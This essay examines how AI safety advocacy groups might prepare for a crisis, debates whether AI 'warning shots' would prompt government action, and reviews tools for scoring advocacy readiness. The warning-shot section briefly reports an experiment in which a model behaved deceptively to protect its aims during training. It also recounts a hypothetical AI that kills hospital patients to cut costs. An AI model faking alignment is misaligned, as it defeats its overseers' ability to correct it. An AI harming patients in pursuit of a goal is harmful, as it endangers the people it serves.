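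Advocacy groups can prepare for a crisis by writing runbooks, which are lists of specific tasks for staff to start as soon as the crisis begins. Some people in AI safety want every organisation to have one ready for a "February 2020" moment, named after the weeks just before COVID-19 took over politics. Each organisation would choose the one to three crises most likely to make AI the top issue in American life, write a detailed runbook for them and update it twice a year. Staff would then use the list to decide what to do in advance. For example, if one task is to call a senator's adviser, someone would get to know that adviser before the crisis.

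Supporters of runbooks argue that officials in a crisis have no time to think, so they rely on what they already know. In 2008 Ben Bernanke, head of the US central bank, drew on his academic research on financial panics. The ideas officials fall back on can also be bad. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government adopted earlier proposals for intelligence reform, but it also went to war with Iraq, an old enemy. Supporters admit that most groups will guess the wrong crisis and that a group that raises a false alarm could damage the credibility of the others, but they still prefer a flawed plan to none. Many people who expect upheaval within two or three years have had no plan beyond flying to Washington and talking to everyone they know there.

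*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay by the blogger gabsherm, argues that AI safety groups already have enough proposals but lack the standing to get them heard. It suggests that they build long-term relationships with congressional staff and become trusted enough to get one of the first calls in a crisis. It also recommends that their proposals be short and already familiar to the relevant officials. The AI industry is far ahead at this, with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists.

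The essay presents all this as a hypothesis to test, and its evidence is weakest on whether an outside group can get its own proposal adopted, the question that matters most to advocacy groups. It cites three laws that the US Congress passed after crises and that drew on existing proposals, but gabsherm acknowledges that all three came from relationships inside government. These cases suggest only that a ready proposal helps an official who is already involved.

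### The strategy as a chain

The plans share a theory of change with at least six links:

1. A crisis comes while governments can still act, and leaves them able to do so. This would be false if developers lost control of a very powerful system without any earlier crisis, or if the first crisis was so severe that governments had no capacity left for regulating AI.
2. People in power see the crisis as an AI problem. It would count against this if investigators traced an incident to an AI system but politicians mostly blamed a foreign enemy or a careless operator.
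3. Prepared people have access to decision-makers. Officials' diaries and the witness lists for hearings could show this to be false, if officials consulted only their own staff and the companies.
4. The group's proposal is usable. This fails if officials who want to act put the text aside because it does not fit the crisis, or because no agency could carry it out.
5. The proposal beats its rivals. This fails if the government instead adopts a company's voluntary code, bans freely downloadable models or spends more on AI for defence.
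6. The policy lasts. This fails if a later government stops paying for it, does not enforce it or repeals it, as President Trump did with President Biden's executive order on AI.

Suppose that each link has a 70% chance of holding if all the earlier ones have held. As before, the numbers are invented. The chance that the whole chain holds is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.118, or about 12%

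A group may therefore be likely to fail even if each step is likely to succeed. The strategy may still be worthwhile if the alternative is worse. Suppose an unprepared group has only a 40% chance each of gaining access, having a usable proposal and beating its rivals, with the other three steps unchanged. Its chance of success is 0.7³ × 0.4³, or about 2%. Preparation thus adds almost ten percentage points, which could be worth a great deal if the policy prevents a catastrophe.

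The links are not independent, however, and the 12% figure holds only if 70% is the right number at each step after taking account of everything that came before. The type of crisis affects nearly all of them. Wilkinson and colleagues expect lasting agreements mainly from crises that have a clear cause, harm all the major powers equally and occur in fields with respected experts and existing institutions. Suppose half of all crises are of this favourable type, and that each of the last five links then has a 90% chance of holding. In the other half, each has a 50% chance. The average for each link is still 70%, but the chance of overall success rises to about 22%:

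0.7 × (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵) ÷ 2 = 0.218

Success at one step can also make another harder. If everyone blames AI for a crisis, a group will get more attention but also more competition, because every lobby with an interest in AI will want to shape the response. If this halved the group's chance of beating its rivals, from 70% to 35%, its overall chance of success would fall from 12% to 6%. Access to officials can also affect how people understand the crisis, since an official may accept a trusted adviser's account of what went wrong.

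Finding the weakest link matters more than improving every link a little. Raising a link from 10% to 30% would triple the chance of success, while raising one from 70% to 100% would increase it by less than half. The plans differ on which link is weakest. Much of the Chatham House paper is about having usable texts and institutions, while gabsherm is more worried about access.

### Whether warning shots will help

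In debates about AI, a warning shot is an alarming but survivable incident that might prompt governments to act. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that early arguments about AI safety often assumed a catastrophe would come without one. That assumption now looks weaker, partly because AI systems' abilities are so uneven, but the essay says almost nobody is working on how to prepare.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks many people in AI safety fantasize about being rescued by an AI disaster. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), she objects to hoping for a disaster at all and argues that one would not help unless people already knew how to interpret it.

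Elmore imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. News of the deaths emerges one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on. Some people who accept the finding debate whether doctors should have kept those patients alive.

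Elmore argues that a warning shot works if people already know that what it reveals would confirm the danger, if they recognise it quickly and if it suggests what to do next. ChatGPT was such a warning for Elmore, who knew linguists' arguments about whether a machine could master language. Within months, Elmore left a job in another field and started PauseAI US. Other events had less effect. When Anthropic found in an experiment that a model behaved deceptively to protect its aims during training, experts argued about whether this was the danger they had predicted. Meanwhile, the public got used to chatbots that lie. Because nobody can predict which incident will come, Elmore wants campaigners to teach the public about AI's dangers in general.

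The hospital story is plausible but invented, and few people had thought as much about talking machines before ChatGPT as Elmore had. Still, the argument reveals a gap in the other plans, which mostly prepare officials and experts. If the public blames a power cut, a minister has little reason to consider the treaty.

In the comments on Elmore's post, Stefan Torges replied that political scientists have fairly good support for the idea that shocks lead to policy change. Torges added that ChatGPT had already produced a burst of activity, though not much of it lasted, but did not think the Anthropic experiment was such a shock. Torges and Elmore agreed that advocates would still need to do a lot of groundwork.

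Another commenter, Jack_S, suggested hoping for "windows of opportunity" instead of warning shots, which removes the moral objection. Jack_S also argued that a group that expects such windows should behave differently from one that expects to persuade people gradually, by keeping some proposals in reserve, building relationships before pushing for change and avoiding claims that would damage its credibility now but might sound reasonable in a crisis. Elmore agreed with these suggestions but said that they would work only if other people were doing the slow work of persuasion. The advice about credibility is harder to reconcile with Elmore's position than this reply implies, because if advocates save their most alarming claims for a crisis, the public will not have heard them beforehand.

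Owen Cotton-Barratt complained that Elmore had attacked a weak version of the idea. Elmore answered that nobody in AI safety seemed to have a better version. Better versions now exist. Wilkinson and colleagues, the supporters of runbooks, and gabsherm all assume that a crisis will mainly help those who have prepared for it. Elmore's objection is strong against people who simply wait for a crisis, but against these plans it is mostly an argument about whom to prepare.

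Will Aldred quoted an older and more basic criticism that calling an event a "warning shot" is an interpretation. By definition, nothing terrible has happened yet, so one person can see a narrow escape where another sees a minor bug that engineers soon fixed. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, many people found it funny. If the criticism is right, opponents can accept every fact about an incident and still deny that it was a warning.

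A commenter called dsj thought accidents were useful mainly to engineers, who can study them as investigators study plane crashes. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, uses similar examples to argue that an accident may teach AI developers less than it would teach other engineers. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to find and correct the fault. AI developers don't understand their systems nearly as well.

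The most detailed analysis is *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay that proposes eight tests for a useful incident. The incident must be likely, early enough, vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development because of it, and advocates must have a workable policy ready. The essay applies all but the last test to several kinds of incident.

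A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be vivid, but AI's role would be hard to prove. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began, and they would find it even harder to show that AI had helped to design a virus. Governments might also want more AI to develop treatments. Cyberattacks are more likely, and AI's role in them may be easier to detect, but here too the natural response is to buy AI systems for defence. The essay also compares two earlier cyberattacks. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline did no physical damage, but Americans remembered it because they had to queue for petrol.

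The essay concludes that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an appropriate response, but this depends heavily on what counts as appropriate. The essay's goal is an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, so an incident has to turn people against AI development itself to meet its standard. A group that wants companies to report dangerous failures could succeed after a much less dramatic event, even one that also led governments to spend more on AI.

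The essay's tests are also in some tension with Elmore's advice, because they call for an incident to surprise people, while Elmore wants people to know beforehand what an incident would mean. Both are possible if people understand a danger but do not expect to see it so soon. However, years of warnings about a particular kind of attack could make the attack seem normal when it comes.

Some people doubt that governments need a disaster before they will act. Another 2026 essay, *Warning shots*, argues that politicians could wait for accidents in other industries because their own lives were not at stake. AI might kill everyone, including them, so leaders who understood this would treat it like the threat of war. Governments understood how destructive nuclear weapons would be before anyone had exploded one. But leaders may take a danger seriously and still fail to control it. As the essay notes,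 the United States and the Soviet Union both said after the Second World War that they wanted complete disarmament, but they could not agree on the details. One reader replied that most people need something visceral to change their minds, although a film or a realistic story might be enough.

### Winning what is possible now

Groups can pursue smaller gains while they wait for a crisis. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser credits most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who worked for years, mostly out of public view. Examples include the network of AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice under the EU AI Act, companies' own safety policies and export controls on advanced chips. No disaster preceded any of these, though some benefited from the attention that followed ChatGPT. The main American chip controls came nearly two months before ChatGPT's release.

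Small gains can also help in a later crisis. If governments mostly expand existing institutions, as Wilkinson and colleagues believe, a modest law passed this year could be the basis for a much stronger one. For example, a law that made companies report serious incidents would give officials some data, a legal definition and a team that knew the subject. If this raised the chance of having a usable proposal from 70% to 90%, the overall chance in the earlier example would rise from 12% to 15%. The law would be useful even if no crisis came.

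Negotiating the wording of a minor bill leaves staff less time to prepare for a larger one. Kingdon observed that officials may lose interest after taking a small step, which suggests that a weak law could delay a strong one. Some advocates also think that funders have paid for plenty of research but too few people to promote its results.

Still, a group that works only on preparation cannot find out whether officials will use what it has prepared. Getting even one clause into a minor bill shows a group which officials return its calls, what objections they raise and whether their lawyers accept its wording. An evaluator can learn the same things from the bill, years before a crisis.

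## Scoring readiness, capacity and political support

An evaluator can learn a good deal about an advocacy group from a minor bill, but in some years no suitable bill comes up. Evaluators have therefore developed scoring tools they can use at any time.

A capacity indicator measures what an organisation can do, based on factors such as its skills, staff and alliances. A readiness indicator measures whether a group could use its proposal immediately if a policy window opened. A group with four lawyers has the capacity to write a bill, but it is not ready if it has not written one. A two-person group with a finished bill and a willing sponsor may be ready, even though it could not manage a second campaign.

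Writers on evaluation often treat capacity and readiness as the same. The introduction to Alliance for Justice's *ACT! Quick* (2020), a short questionnaire for advocacy groups, uses the terms as synonyms, and Reisman and colleagues present capacity assessment as a way to measure readiness. The difference matters in AI governance because a funder who pays for staff and training could see capacity rise for years without anyone writing a usable policy text.

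### What an organisation is able to do

Alliance for Justice, an American association of more than 120 progressive organisations, published its first capacity assessment in 2005 with the George Gund Foundation. *A Handbook of Data Collection Tools*, by Reisman, Gienapp and Stachowiak, describes the assessment's nine indicators, which cover the organisation itself, its relationships, and its knowledge and skills. Staff rate statements about their group on a five-step scale from "true, and functioning well" to "not true and not desired". The last answer is for things the group has chosen not to do. Marcia Egbert and Susan Hoechstetter, who worked for the two organisations behind the tool, argued that funders should count new capacity as a key outcome because it is often the most visible progress advocates make.

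The current version, Alliance for Justice's *Advocacy Capacity Tool* (2020), has 18 indicators. They cover planning, the conduct of advocacy, work with particular institutions such as legislatures and courts, and internal matters such as money and decision-making. Each indicator has four statements, which staff rate from 1 ("not strong", or "rarely" or "never" true) to 4 ("very strong" or "always" true). The statements on influencing decision-makers are that the group follows what officials do, gives them information, keeps in touch throughout the year and builds relationships with elected officials of any party. An indicator's score is the average of its four ratings. The printed formula always divides by four, so a group that marks one statement "not applicable" has to adjust the calculation itself or accept a lower score.

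For many indicators, staff also record how much they rely on partners. A low score for media relations may not matter if an ally handles the press. Alliance for Justice tells users that a high score in every category is not the goal, and that scores reflect capacity, "not the quality of your work".

The tool is only a loose fit for a group waiting for an AI crisis. It covers ballot measures and voter education, which such a group may never need. An optional statement about a crisis communications strategy refers to bad press or trouble inside the organisation. Whether leaders make timely decisions is more relevant. A group could also give itself full marks for legislative advocacy by commenting on other people's bills, without having drafted one of its own.

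People filling in the form can also interpret words such as "usually" and "sometimes" differently. KIDS COUNT, a Casey Foundation project that tracks children's welfare in each American state, uses a self-assessment with written definitions. To rate its analysis of state legislation "outstanding", a local project must consistently track bills, attend hearings or read the official records, and report on what the bills would mean for children. Two people who apply that definition are more likely to agree on the rating.

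Another way to improve the scores is to have outsiders rate the group too. Foster and colleagues did this in Consumer Voices for Coverage, one of the health-insurance initiatives they evaluated. The grantees, the evaluators and the programme's national office separately rated six capacities, including coalition building and policy analysis, from 1 to 5. The evaluators and the national office tended to rate the grantees somewhat lower than the grantees rated themselves. Some grantees had also compared their capacities with one another instead of using the scale as written. The evaluators averaged the three sets of scores, adjusted them for each group's starting point and repeated the exercise two years later.

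*Foundation's Consumer Advocacy Health Reform Initiative Strengthened Groups' Effectiveness*, a summary of a *Health Affairs* article, reports that over three years the programme strengthened consumer advocacy groups' capacity and increased consumers' influence in policy debates. This would be expected if capacity brings influence, but the programme began in 2008 and Congress passed a major health reform in 2010, which would have given consumer groups more chances to be heard even without the programme.

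People in the field disagree about which capacities matter most. In the research that Morariu and Brennan describe, advocates considered research and communications among the most important, while funders stressed strong leadership, which the advocates had not mentioned. An evaluator who adds all the scores together is guessing that every capacity matters equally.

### Changes outside the organisation

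Capacity is only one of six outcome categories in the Casey Foundation's guide. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Category | What changes | Example in AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in social norms | Public knowledge, attitudes, values and behaviour | More people think AI developers should report serious incidents. |
| Strengthened organisational capacity | Skills, staff, leadership, finances and planning | A group hires a lawyer who has drafted federal bills. |
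| Strengthened alliances | Cooperation between partners, including unlikely ones | A trade union and an AI safety group agree on a joint proposal. |
| Strengthened base of support | Backing from the public, interest groups and opinion leaders | A well-known business leader begins to speak in favour of the proposal. |
| Improved policies | Development, adoption, funding and enforcement of policy | A legislature passes a reporting law and pays for its enforcement. |
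| Changes in impact | People's lives and physical conditions | Fewer people suffer harm from AI failures. |

Reisman and colleagues do not claim that these changes happen in order, but they think policies rarely improve without some of the others. They illustrate the categories with Mothers Against Drunk Driving, an American campaign group founded in 1980 that grew to more than 400 local chapters. Between 1982 and 2004, the share of traffic deaths that involved alcohol fell from 60% to 39%. Reisman and colleagues say the group certainly did not cause all of this progress but very probably contributed to it. This judgement is reasonable, though they do not estimate what would have happened without the group.

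A funder can use the categories to see what kind of progress a grant is meant to produce, but they are less useful for judging readiness. Public attitudes, staff, alliances and support can all improve before a crisis, and the funded group may still have no document ready for a minister to sign.

### Nine conditions for a winnable campaign

Barkhorn, Huttner and Blau's *Assessing Advocacy* (2013) comes closer to measuring readiness. It presents a framework that the consultancy Redstone Strategy Group developed with several foundations and campaigns after reviewing about a dozen earlier models, including Kingdon's. A campaign is more likely to succeed if more of these conditions hold:

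1. The legislature, agency or court concerned works well enough to make a decision.
2. A policy window is open.
3. A feasible solution exists, with evidence that it works.
4. The campaign has a flexible plan ready to carry out.
5. It has strong leaders.
6. It has allies who can sway the necessary decision-makers.
7. The relevant parts of the public actively support the solution.
8. Supporters inside government are powerful enough to overcome the opposition.
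9. The body that would carry out the policy is willing and able to do so.

The simplest way to use the list is to mark each condition as present or absent. Users can also score each one from 1 ("not at all" present) to 5 ("fully" present), or use the scores to estimate the chance of success. The average of conditions 1 to 3 gives the chance that the proposal reaches the agenda, the average of conditions 4 to 8 gives the chance that the government adopts it, and condition 9 gives the chance that the policy is carried out. Users then multiply the chances for the stages the campaign has not yet completed.

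The details of the formula vary between campaigns. Suppose that a score of 1 means 0% and each further point adds 25 percentage points. An invented AI group has a good bill but no policy window. It scores 4, 1 and 4 on the first three conditions, an average of 3, or 50%. On the next five it scores 4, 4, 3, 2 and 3, an average of 3.2, or 55%. The agency that would enforce the bill scores 3, or 50%. The estimate is:

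0.50 × 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.1375, or about 14%

If a crisis then opens a window and condition 2 rises from 1 to 5, the first average becomes 4.33, or 83%, and the overall estimate rises to about 23%.

Multiplying the stages makes sense because a strong coalition cannot make up for an agency that cannot enforce the law. Within each stage, though, the formula averages the conditions, so a good bill partly makes up for a closed window. On Kingdon's account, the group's chance with no window should be close to zero, not 14%. A group preparing for a crisis would do better to score the other conditions as they would be if a window opened, and to estimate the chance of a window separately.

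Users estimate a campaign's contribution by scoring the conditions with and without its work and taking the difference. The Western Energy Project used the framework in its campaign to limit oil shale leasing on public land and estimated that its involvement raised the chance of success from about one in five to about one in two. The Hewlett Foundation used it to compare clean-electricity campaigns in ten states and one region. For the top state, the foundation estimated the chance of success with its grants at about 90% and the contribution of the work it would fund at 50%.

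These percentages may be badly wrong, but scoring the conditions can still reveal a mistake. The Western Energy Project noticed that it had been courting supporters in government who had no authority over the decision it wanted, so it turned to people who did.

Barkhorn, Huttner and Blau say the framework has been used in the field but report no systematic comparison of its estimates with results. The completed campaign they describe was for the Wyoming Range, where Congress protected 1.2 million acres from new drilling in 2009. The campaign lost its main champion when Senator Craig Thomas died in 2007, and it had to find another while high petrol prices were making drilling more popular. They estimate the advocates' contribution at around 60%. Since the outcome was already known, the case cannot test whether the framework predicts wins.

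A real test of the scores would need many campaigns, with scores recorded in advance. If campaigns rated at 50% won only 30% of the time, an evaluator would need about 47 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level. Barkhorn, Huttner and Blau cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that simple formulas with equal weights often predict well. That is a good reason to try such a formula, but the inputs here are opinions about a campaign, often from people who want it to go ahead. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in 2011 that funders should assess advocates instead of campaigns.

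### Rating the policymakers

The Harvard Family Research Project developed a separate method for measuring political support because counts of bills, co-sponsors and votes seemed inadequate. At least three to five advocates rate each policymaker, either agreeing on a score or averaging their separate scores (Coffman and Reed, *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation*).

| Score | Support for the policy | Influence | Rater's confidence |
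|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No evidence of support, or opposed | Meets at most one of six criteria | A guess from unreliable information |
| 2 | Has spoken favourably, perhaps only in private | Meets at least two | A fairly informed guess |
| 3 | Sometimes acts in support, beyond voting | Meets three or four, or sits on a key committee | Direct contact or a trusted source |
| 4 | A well-known champion who regularly takes the lead | Meets five or six, holds a leadership post or chairs a key committee | Not used |

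The six criteria for influence are membership of the majority party, relevant expertise, seniority, reputation, a seat on a key committee and a formal leadership position. Advocates in one state used the method every year to rate every member of both legislative houses, as well as local figures such as sheriffs and mayors. The method takes little extra effort because advocates already gather this information for their own work.

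The lowest support score, 1, covers both opponents and people who have never thought about the issue. The score therefore stays at 1 when a group persuades a hostile committee chair to become neutral, even though that may be the group's most important work of the year.

Averages can hide a more serious problem. Suppose that advocates want a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents. A key committee of five members must approve the bill, and its chair decides whether to hold a vote. These ratings are invented:

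| Member | Influence | Support, year 1 | Support, year 2 | Confidence, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Member A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Member B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Member C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Member D | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **Average support** | | **1.6** | **2.8** | |

Average support has risen by 75%, but the bill is no closer to a vote because the chair's position has not changed. A report to a funder that gave only the average would therefore overstate progress.

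Weighting the scores by influence barely helps. Everyone on a key committee scores at least 3 for influence, so the chair counts for only a third more than a member with no scheduling power. The weighted average rises from 1.6 to 2.7. An evaluator should instead list the people whose consent the bill needs and report their scores separately.

The change among the other members may still be valuable, because the bill could now pass by four votes to one if a crisis pressured the chair to hold a vote. The confidence scores are a reason for caution about that count, since the rating for Member C is a guess, perhaps based on an aide's remark at a reception that the member "loves" the idea. Without Member C, the bill would still have three votes, but losing one more would defeat it.

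### A readiness scale for an AI crisis

None of these tools was designed for a group that may wait years for its opportunity. A short scale for such a group could cover the four things it would need on the first day of a crisis:

| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill text | None | A policy paper or outline | A complete draft | A draft that government or legislative lawyers have checked |
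| Named sponsor | None | A legislator has shown interest | A legislator has agreed to introduce it | That legislator also sits on the relevant committee |
| Staff who will take a call | None | Officials' staff have met the group | One relevant office has asked for its help | Several relevant offices have done so in the past year |
| Rehearsed plan | None | A written plan | Every task has a named person and a substitute | The group has rehearsed it in the past six months and fixed the faults |

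Each score would need evidence that an outsider could check, such as an email from a legislator's office or notes from the rehearsal. The group should report all four scores rather than a total. For example, a group that scores 3, 0, 3 and 3 has a higher total (9) than one that scores 2 on everything (8), even though the first group has nobody to introduce its bill.

The scores would also depend on the crisis. A draft law on reporting incidents might be useful after a failure at a hospital but help little after an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. The group could score itself against two or three crises to see whether it had prepared for only one. It would need to repeat the exercise after every election, since a sponsor may lose office and the staff who knew the group may leave too.

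Even a perfect score would cover only two of the six links in the strategy's chain: access to officials and a usable proposal.

### Counting fellows and drafts

Several organisations prepare people for work in AI policy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service and TechCongress support people with technical knowledge while they work in American government offices, and GovAI runs fellowships for researchers. Other institutes mainly write reports and model bills. The figures that are easiest for such organisations to publish do not always measure readiness.

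| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Applications received, briefings held or reports published | Activity |
| Fellows placed in government | Activity, and some capacity if they learn the work |
| Former fellows still in AI policy after two years | Capacity |
| Former fellows in posts that would handle an AI crisis | Capacity, and readiness if they know a usable proposal |
| Draft bills written | Activity, and readiness if the drafts are complete |
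| Drafts that a legislator has agreed to introduce | Readiness |
| Requests for help from officials who would handle a crisis | Readiness |

If Dafoe is right that most of the value of AI governance research lies in people rather than written answers, a placement is probably worth more than another report. But a count of placements does not show what the programme added, because some fellows would have found government jobs without it. A programme could compare its fellows with finalists it narrowly rejected. If 70% of the fellows and 60% of the finalists worked in government two years later, the programme's effect would be closer to ten percentage points than to 70.

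An organisation that places a fellow in a senator's office does not necessarily gain access to that office. The fellow works for the senator and may advise against the organisation's own bill, so an evaluator should not count every former fellow as a supporter of one policy.

### Bias and gaming

Advocates know more than most people about what legislators think, but they are rating people they have been trying to persuade, and a low score can look like an admission that the past year's work failed.

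Ratings by people outside an advocacy group can also be unreliable. Whitehurst, Stuit and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring the Influence of Education Advocacy*, studied a 2012 Louisiana law that expanded school choice, partly through vouchers for private schools. They asked legislators and political insiders to rate the influence of several advocacy groups, one of which did not exist. The invented group's average rating was well above the lowest possible score, so in a survey without such a check, a group with almost no influence could appear to have a moderate amount. The real groups scored higher than the invented one, some by a wide margin.

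Respondents also gave higher ratings to groups that shared their position on the law. They could not distinguish the groups by their methods, even though one had concentrated on elections and another on the media. Interviews gave better information about methods but cost much more. Brookings' follow-up, *Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy* (2016), also covered a compromise in North Carolina and a defeat in Tennessee.

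AI governance groups could also include an invented group in their surveys. For example, an evaluator might ask congressional staff which of ten AI organisations they would call in a crisis, with one invented name on the list. If 20% chose the invented organisation, a score of 25% for a real one would be weak evidence that staff rely on it. Evaluators can also check advocates' optimism with the bellwether method, which involves interviewing insiders who have no special connection to the issue.

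Scores become less informative when money depends on them. In the earlier invented example, finding a willing legislator raised the chance that a group was prepared from 50% to 73%. Suppose that funders start to reward groups for having a sponsor. Unprepared groups look for legislators who will put their names to almost anything, and the share that find one rises from 30% to 70%. Prepared groups try harder too, and their figure rises from 80% to 95%. Finding a sponsor now raises the chance that a group is prepared only to:

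0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) = 0.58, or 58%

A funder can reduce the problem by checking a few scores in detail without saying in advance which ones. For example, it could phone the sponsor's office and ask what the bill would do.

### Whether high scores go with wins

The Louisiana study also shows why evaluators should record scores before a decision. The two groups that had opposed the law received the lowest influence ratings of any real groups. These groups may have been weak, or respondents may have thought them weak because the law passed. Whitehurst and colleagues also concluded that Governor Bobby Jindal had dominated the process and that the advocacy groups' efforts may not have been decisive, so even a well-prepared group on the winning side may not have changed the outcome.

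Some of the best available data on the factors associated with winning come from 50CAN, a network of American education campaigns. *Goals, Strategies, Tactics, People and Money* (Magee, 2020) analysed 274 of its campaigns in 17 states between 2011 and 2019. Each local team defined victory in advance, and national staff judged the result at the end of the year. The teams won 134 campaigns, or 49%.

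Directors with a background in politics or government won 57% of the time, compared with 41% for those from education. Campaigns that used grassroots organising won 13 percentage points more often than average, and those that used policy analysis won 13 points less often. If these differences are causal, a funder should care more about political experience than research ability, which many AI governance groups have plenty of.

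These differences in win rates may not reflect cause and effect. A 16-point gap between directors would rarely occur by chance in 274 independent campaigns, but each director could run several, so the campaigns were not independent. The share of directors with political experience also rose from 21% to 81% over the decade, while the network moved towards smaller campaigns and more grassroots organising. Any of these changes could have raised the win rate. Teams may also have turned to policy analysis when a goal was especially difficult. 50CAN also judged its own campaigns, although the targets set in advance left it less room to redefine a loss as a win.

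The campaigns also differed from preparation for an AI crisis. Successful campaigns took 1.6 years on average. Teams achieved 56% of small goals, such as free exams for students from low-income families, but only 22% of large ones, such as a complete reform of school funding. By that standard, a national law on advanced AI would be a large goal, and its supporters might have to keep their bill, sponsor and plan ready for much longer than 1.6 years.

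## Interviewing political insiders with the bellwether method

Advocates have a stake in the result when they rate their own readiness or the politicians they lobby. In the mid-2000s, the Harvard Family Research Project developed the bellwether method, which relies on interviews with people who have less at stake. A bellwether is an influential person, such as a governor's budget adviser or a newspaper's political editor, who follows many policy issues and whose views help show where an issue stands. If several bellwethers bring up an issue without prompting, it has probably reached the government's agenda.

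### How the interviews work

The method has five steps. Evaluators first choose the kinds of people whose opinions matter for the issue. *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda* (Blair, 2007) lists six groups from the original study: policymakers, advocates, researchers, journalists, business representatives and funders. Experts on the subject then nominate individuals, who should differ in party, region and background. According to Coffman and Reed, at least half must have no special connection to the issue.

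In the third step, the evaluators arrange the interviews without revealing which issue they are studying. They then hold the interviews, moving from general questions to specific ones. Finally, they analyse the answers to see how high the issue ranks and whether the interviewees repeat the advocates' arguments.

The original study was about preschool in California. Interviewers first asked for the three issues at the top of the state's agenda, whether or not they concerned children. They asked about preschool only later. Those questions covered who the main supporters and opponents were, whether the state should adopt the policy soon, how likely it was to do so within five years, and what it should worry about when carrying out the policy.

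### What the two unusual rules prevent

Suppose that 15 of 40 interviewees name preschool as a top issue, and all 15 run preschools or sit on education committees. The evaluators have learned only that people who work on preschool think about it. A transport lobbyist who names preschool is more informative, because the idea must have come from outside the lobbyist's own work. Coffman and Reed argue that including people who don't work on an issue makes it easier to link awareness of that issue to advocacy.

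Keeping the topic secret also prevents interviewers from overestimating how much attention an official pays to it. Even an official who has not thought about preschool for a year can talk sensibly about it for ten minutes, and one who knows that the interview is about preschool can read a briefing note beforehand or may politely exaggerate its importance.

The California study only partly followed this rule. Interviewees knew in advance that they would discuss education policy for children. The opening question invited them to think more widely, but a person who expects to discuss schools is more likely to mention preschool. Cook, an evaluator in Seattle, later used the method with a colleague to study campaigns for library funding and education reform. They told interviewees only that the conversation would cover a range of policy issues, which revealed less about the study's focus.

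The topic is also hard to keep secret in a second round of interviews. Someone who spent half an hour answering questions about preschool in 2005 would probably guess the topic in 2008, so the second round needs new people in similar jobs, who can be hard to find. Cook and the colleague drew up a list with their clients but had to rely partly on whoever was available, because bellwethers were busy and some had left office.

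### Preschool in California

The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, a large Californian funder, set out in 2003 to win voluntary, good-quality preschool for every three- and four-year-old in the state by 2013. It made 417 grants worth $77.1 million between 2003 and 2012, according to its *Early Childhood Education in California* (2014).

The Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* explains that the foundation based its strategy on Kingdon's three streams. The foundation paid for research and publicity about the problem, the development of proposals, and work to recruit influential supporters. The evaluators divided their questions the same way, asking whether people thought the problem was pressing, whether the proposals seemed feasible and affordable, and whether support extended across the state. They also wanted to know how likely a policy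 window was to open. According to the Harvard account, people can create windows, a claim Herweg and colleagues would dispute.

The evaluators interviewed 40 bellwethers in 2005. The next year, Californians voted on Proposition 82, which would have taxed wealthy residents to fund preschool for all four-year-olds. The film director Rob Reiner led the campaign. According to *On The Cusp in CA* (2016), advocates elsewhere hoped that a win in the largest state would encourage other states. PACE, a Californian research centre, estimated that the sum involved was at least $23 billion over a decade. The measure aimed to enrol about 70% of four-year-olds in free half-day classes, but about 64% already attended some kind of preschool, so opponents could reasonably ask what the state would get for the money.

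More than 60% of voters rejected the measure in June 2006. Education Week (2006) reported that support had fallen from 52% in April to about 41% just before the vote. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger opposed the measure. A state commission had also paid for advertisements promoting preschool, and Republican legislators questioned whether Reiner was using them to win votes. Reiner denied any wrongdoing but kept a low profile for the last weeks of the campaign. Bruce Fuller, a Berkeley professor who opposed the measure, thought the controversy might have contributed to the defeat but was not the only cause.

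Interviews with bellwethers could not have given much warning of this, because they covered people who influence the legislature and the governor, and voters decide ballot measures directly.

In 2008 the evaluators interviewed more than 70 bellwethers, including 30 at the local level. Coffman, Weiss and colleagues (2009) concluded in *Preschool for California's Children* that preschool was firmly on the state's agenda and that policymakers' support, once only nominal, now existed at both state and local level. Besides the interviews, the Harvard Family Research Project based this conclusion on media coverage, legislation, reports from grantees and policymaker ratings.

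Coffman and colleagues also suggested changes to the foundation's strategy to improve the prospects for the children who needed preschool most. By 2014 the foundation described its aim as preschool for all, "starting with the children who needed it most", and had begun a new ten-year programme on the quality of early learning. Coffman and Reed say that the interviews informed the foundation's strategy and its grantees' messages, but they do not say how much. The defeat at the ballot box was an obvious reason to change course even without the interviews.

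Parker's *Evaluation of the David and Lucile Packard Foundation's Preschool for California's Children* reports that the evaluators changed their approach several times over nine years, sometimes because a method was not working. They also had trouble finding out anything that the foundation's staff did not already know. This is a serious limitation for a funder whose staff already talk to politicians every week. Bellwether interviews are probably worth more to a funder without such contacts, or to a board that wants to check what its staff report.

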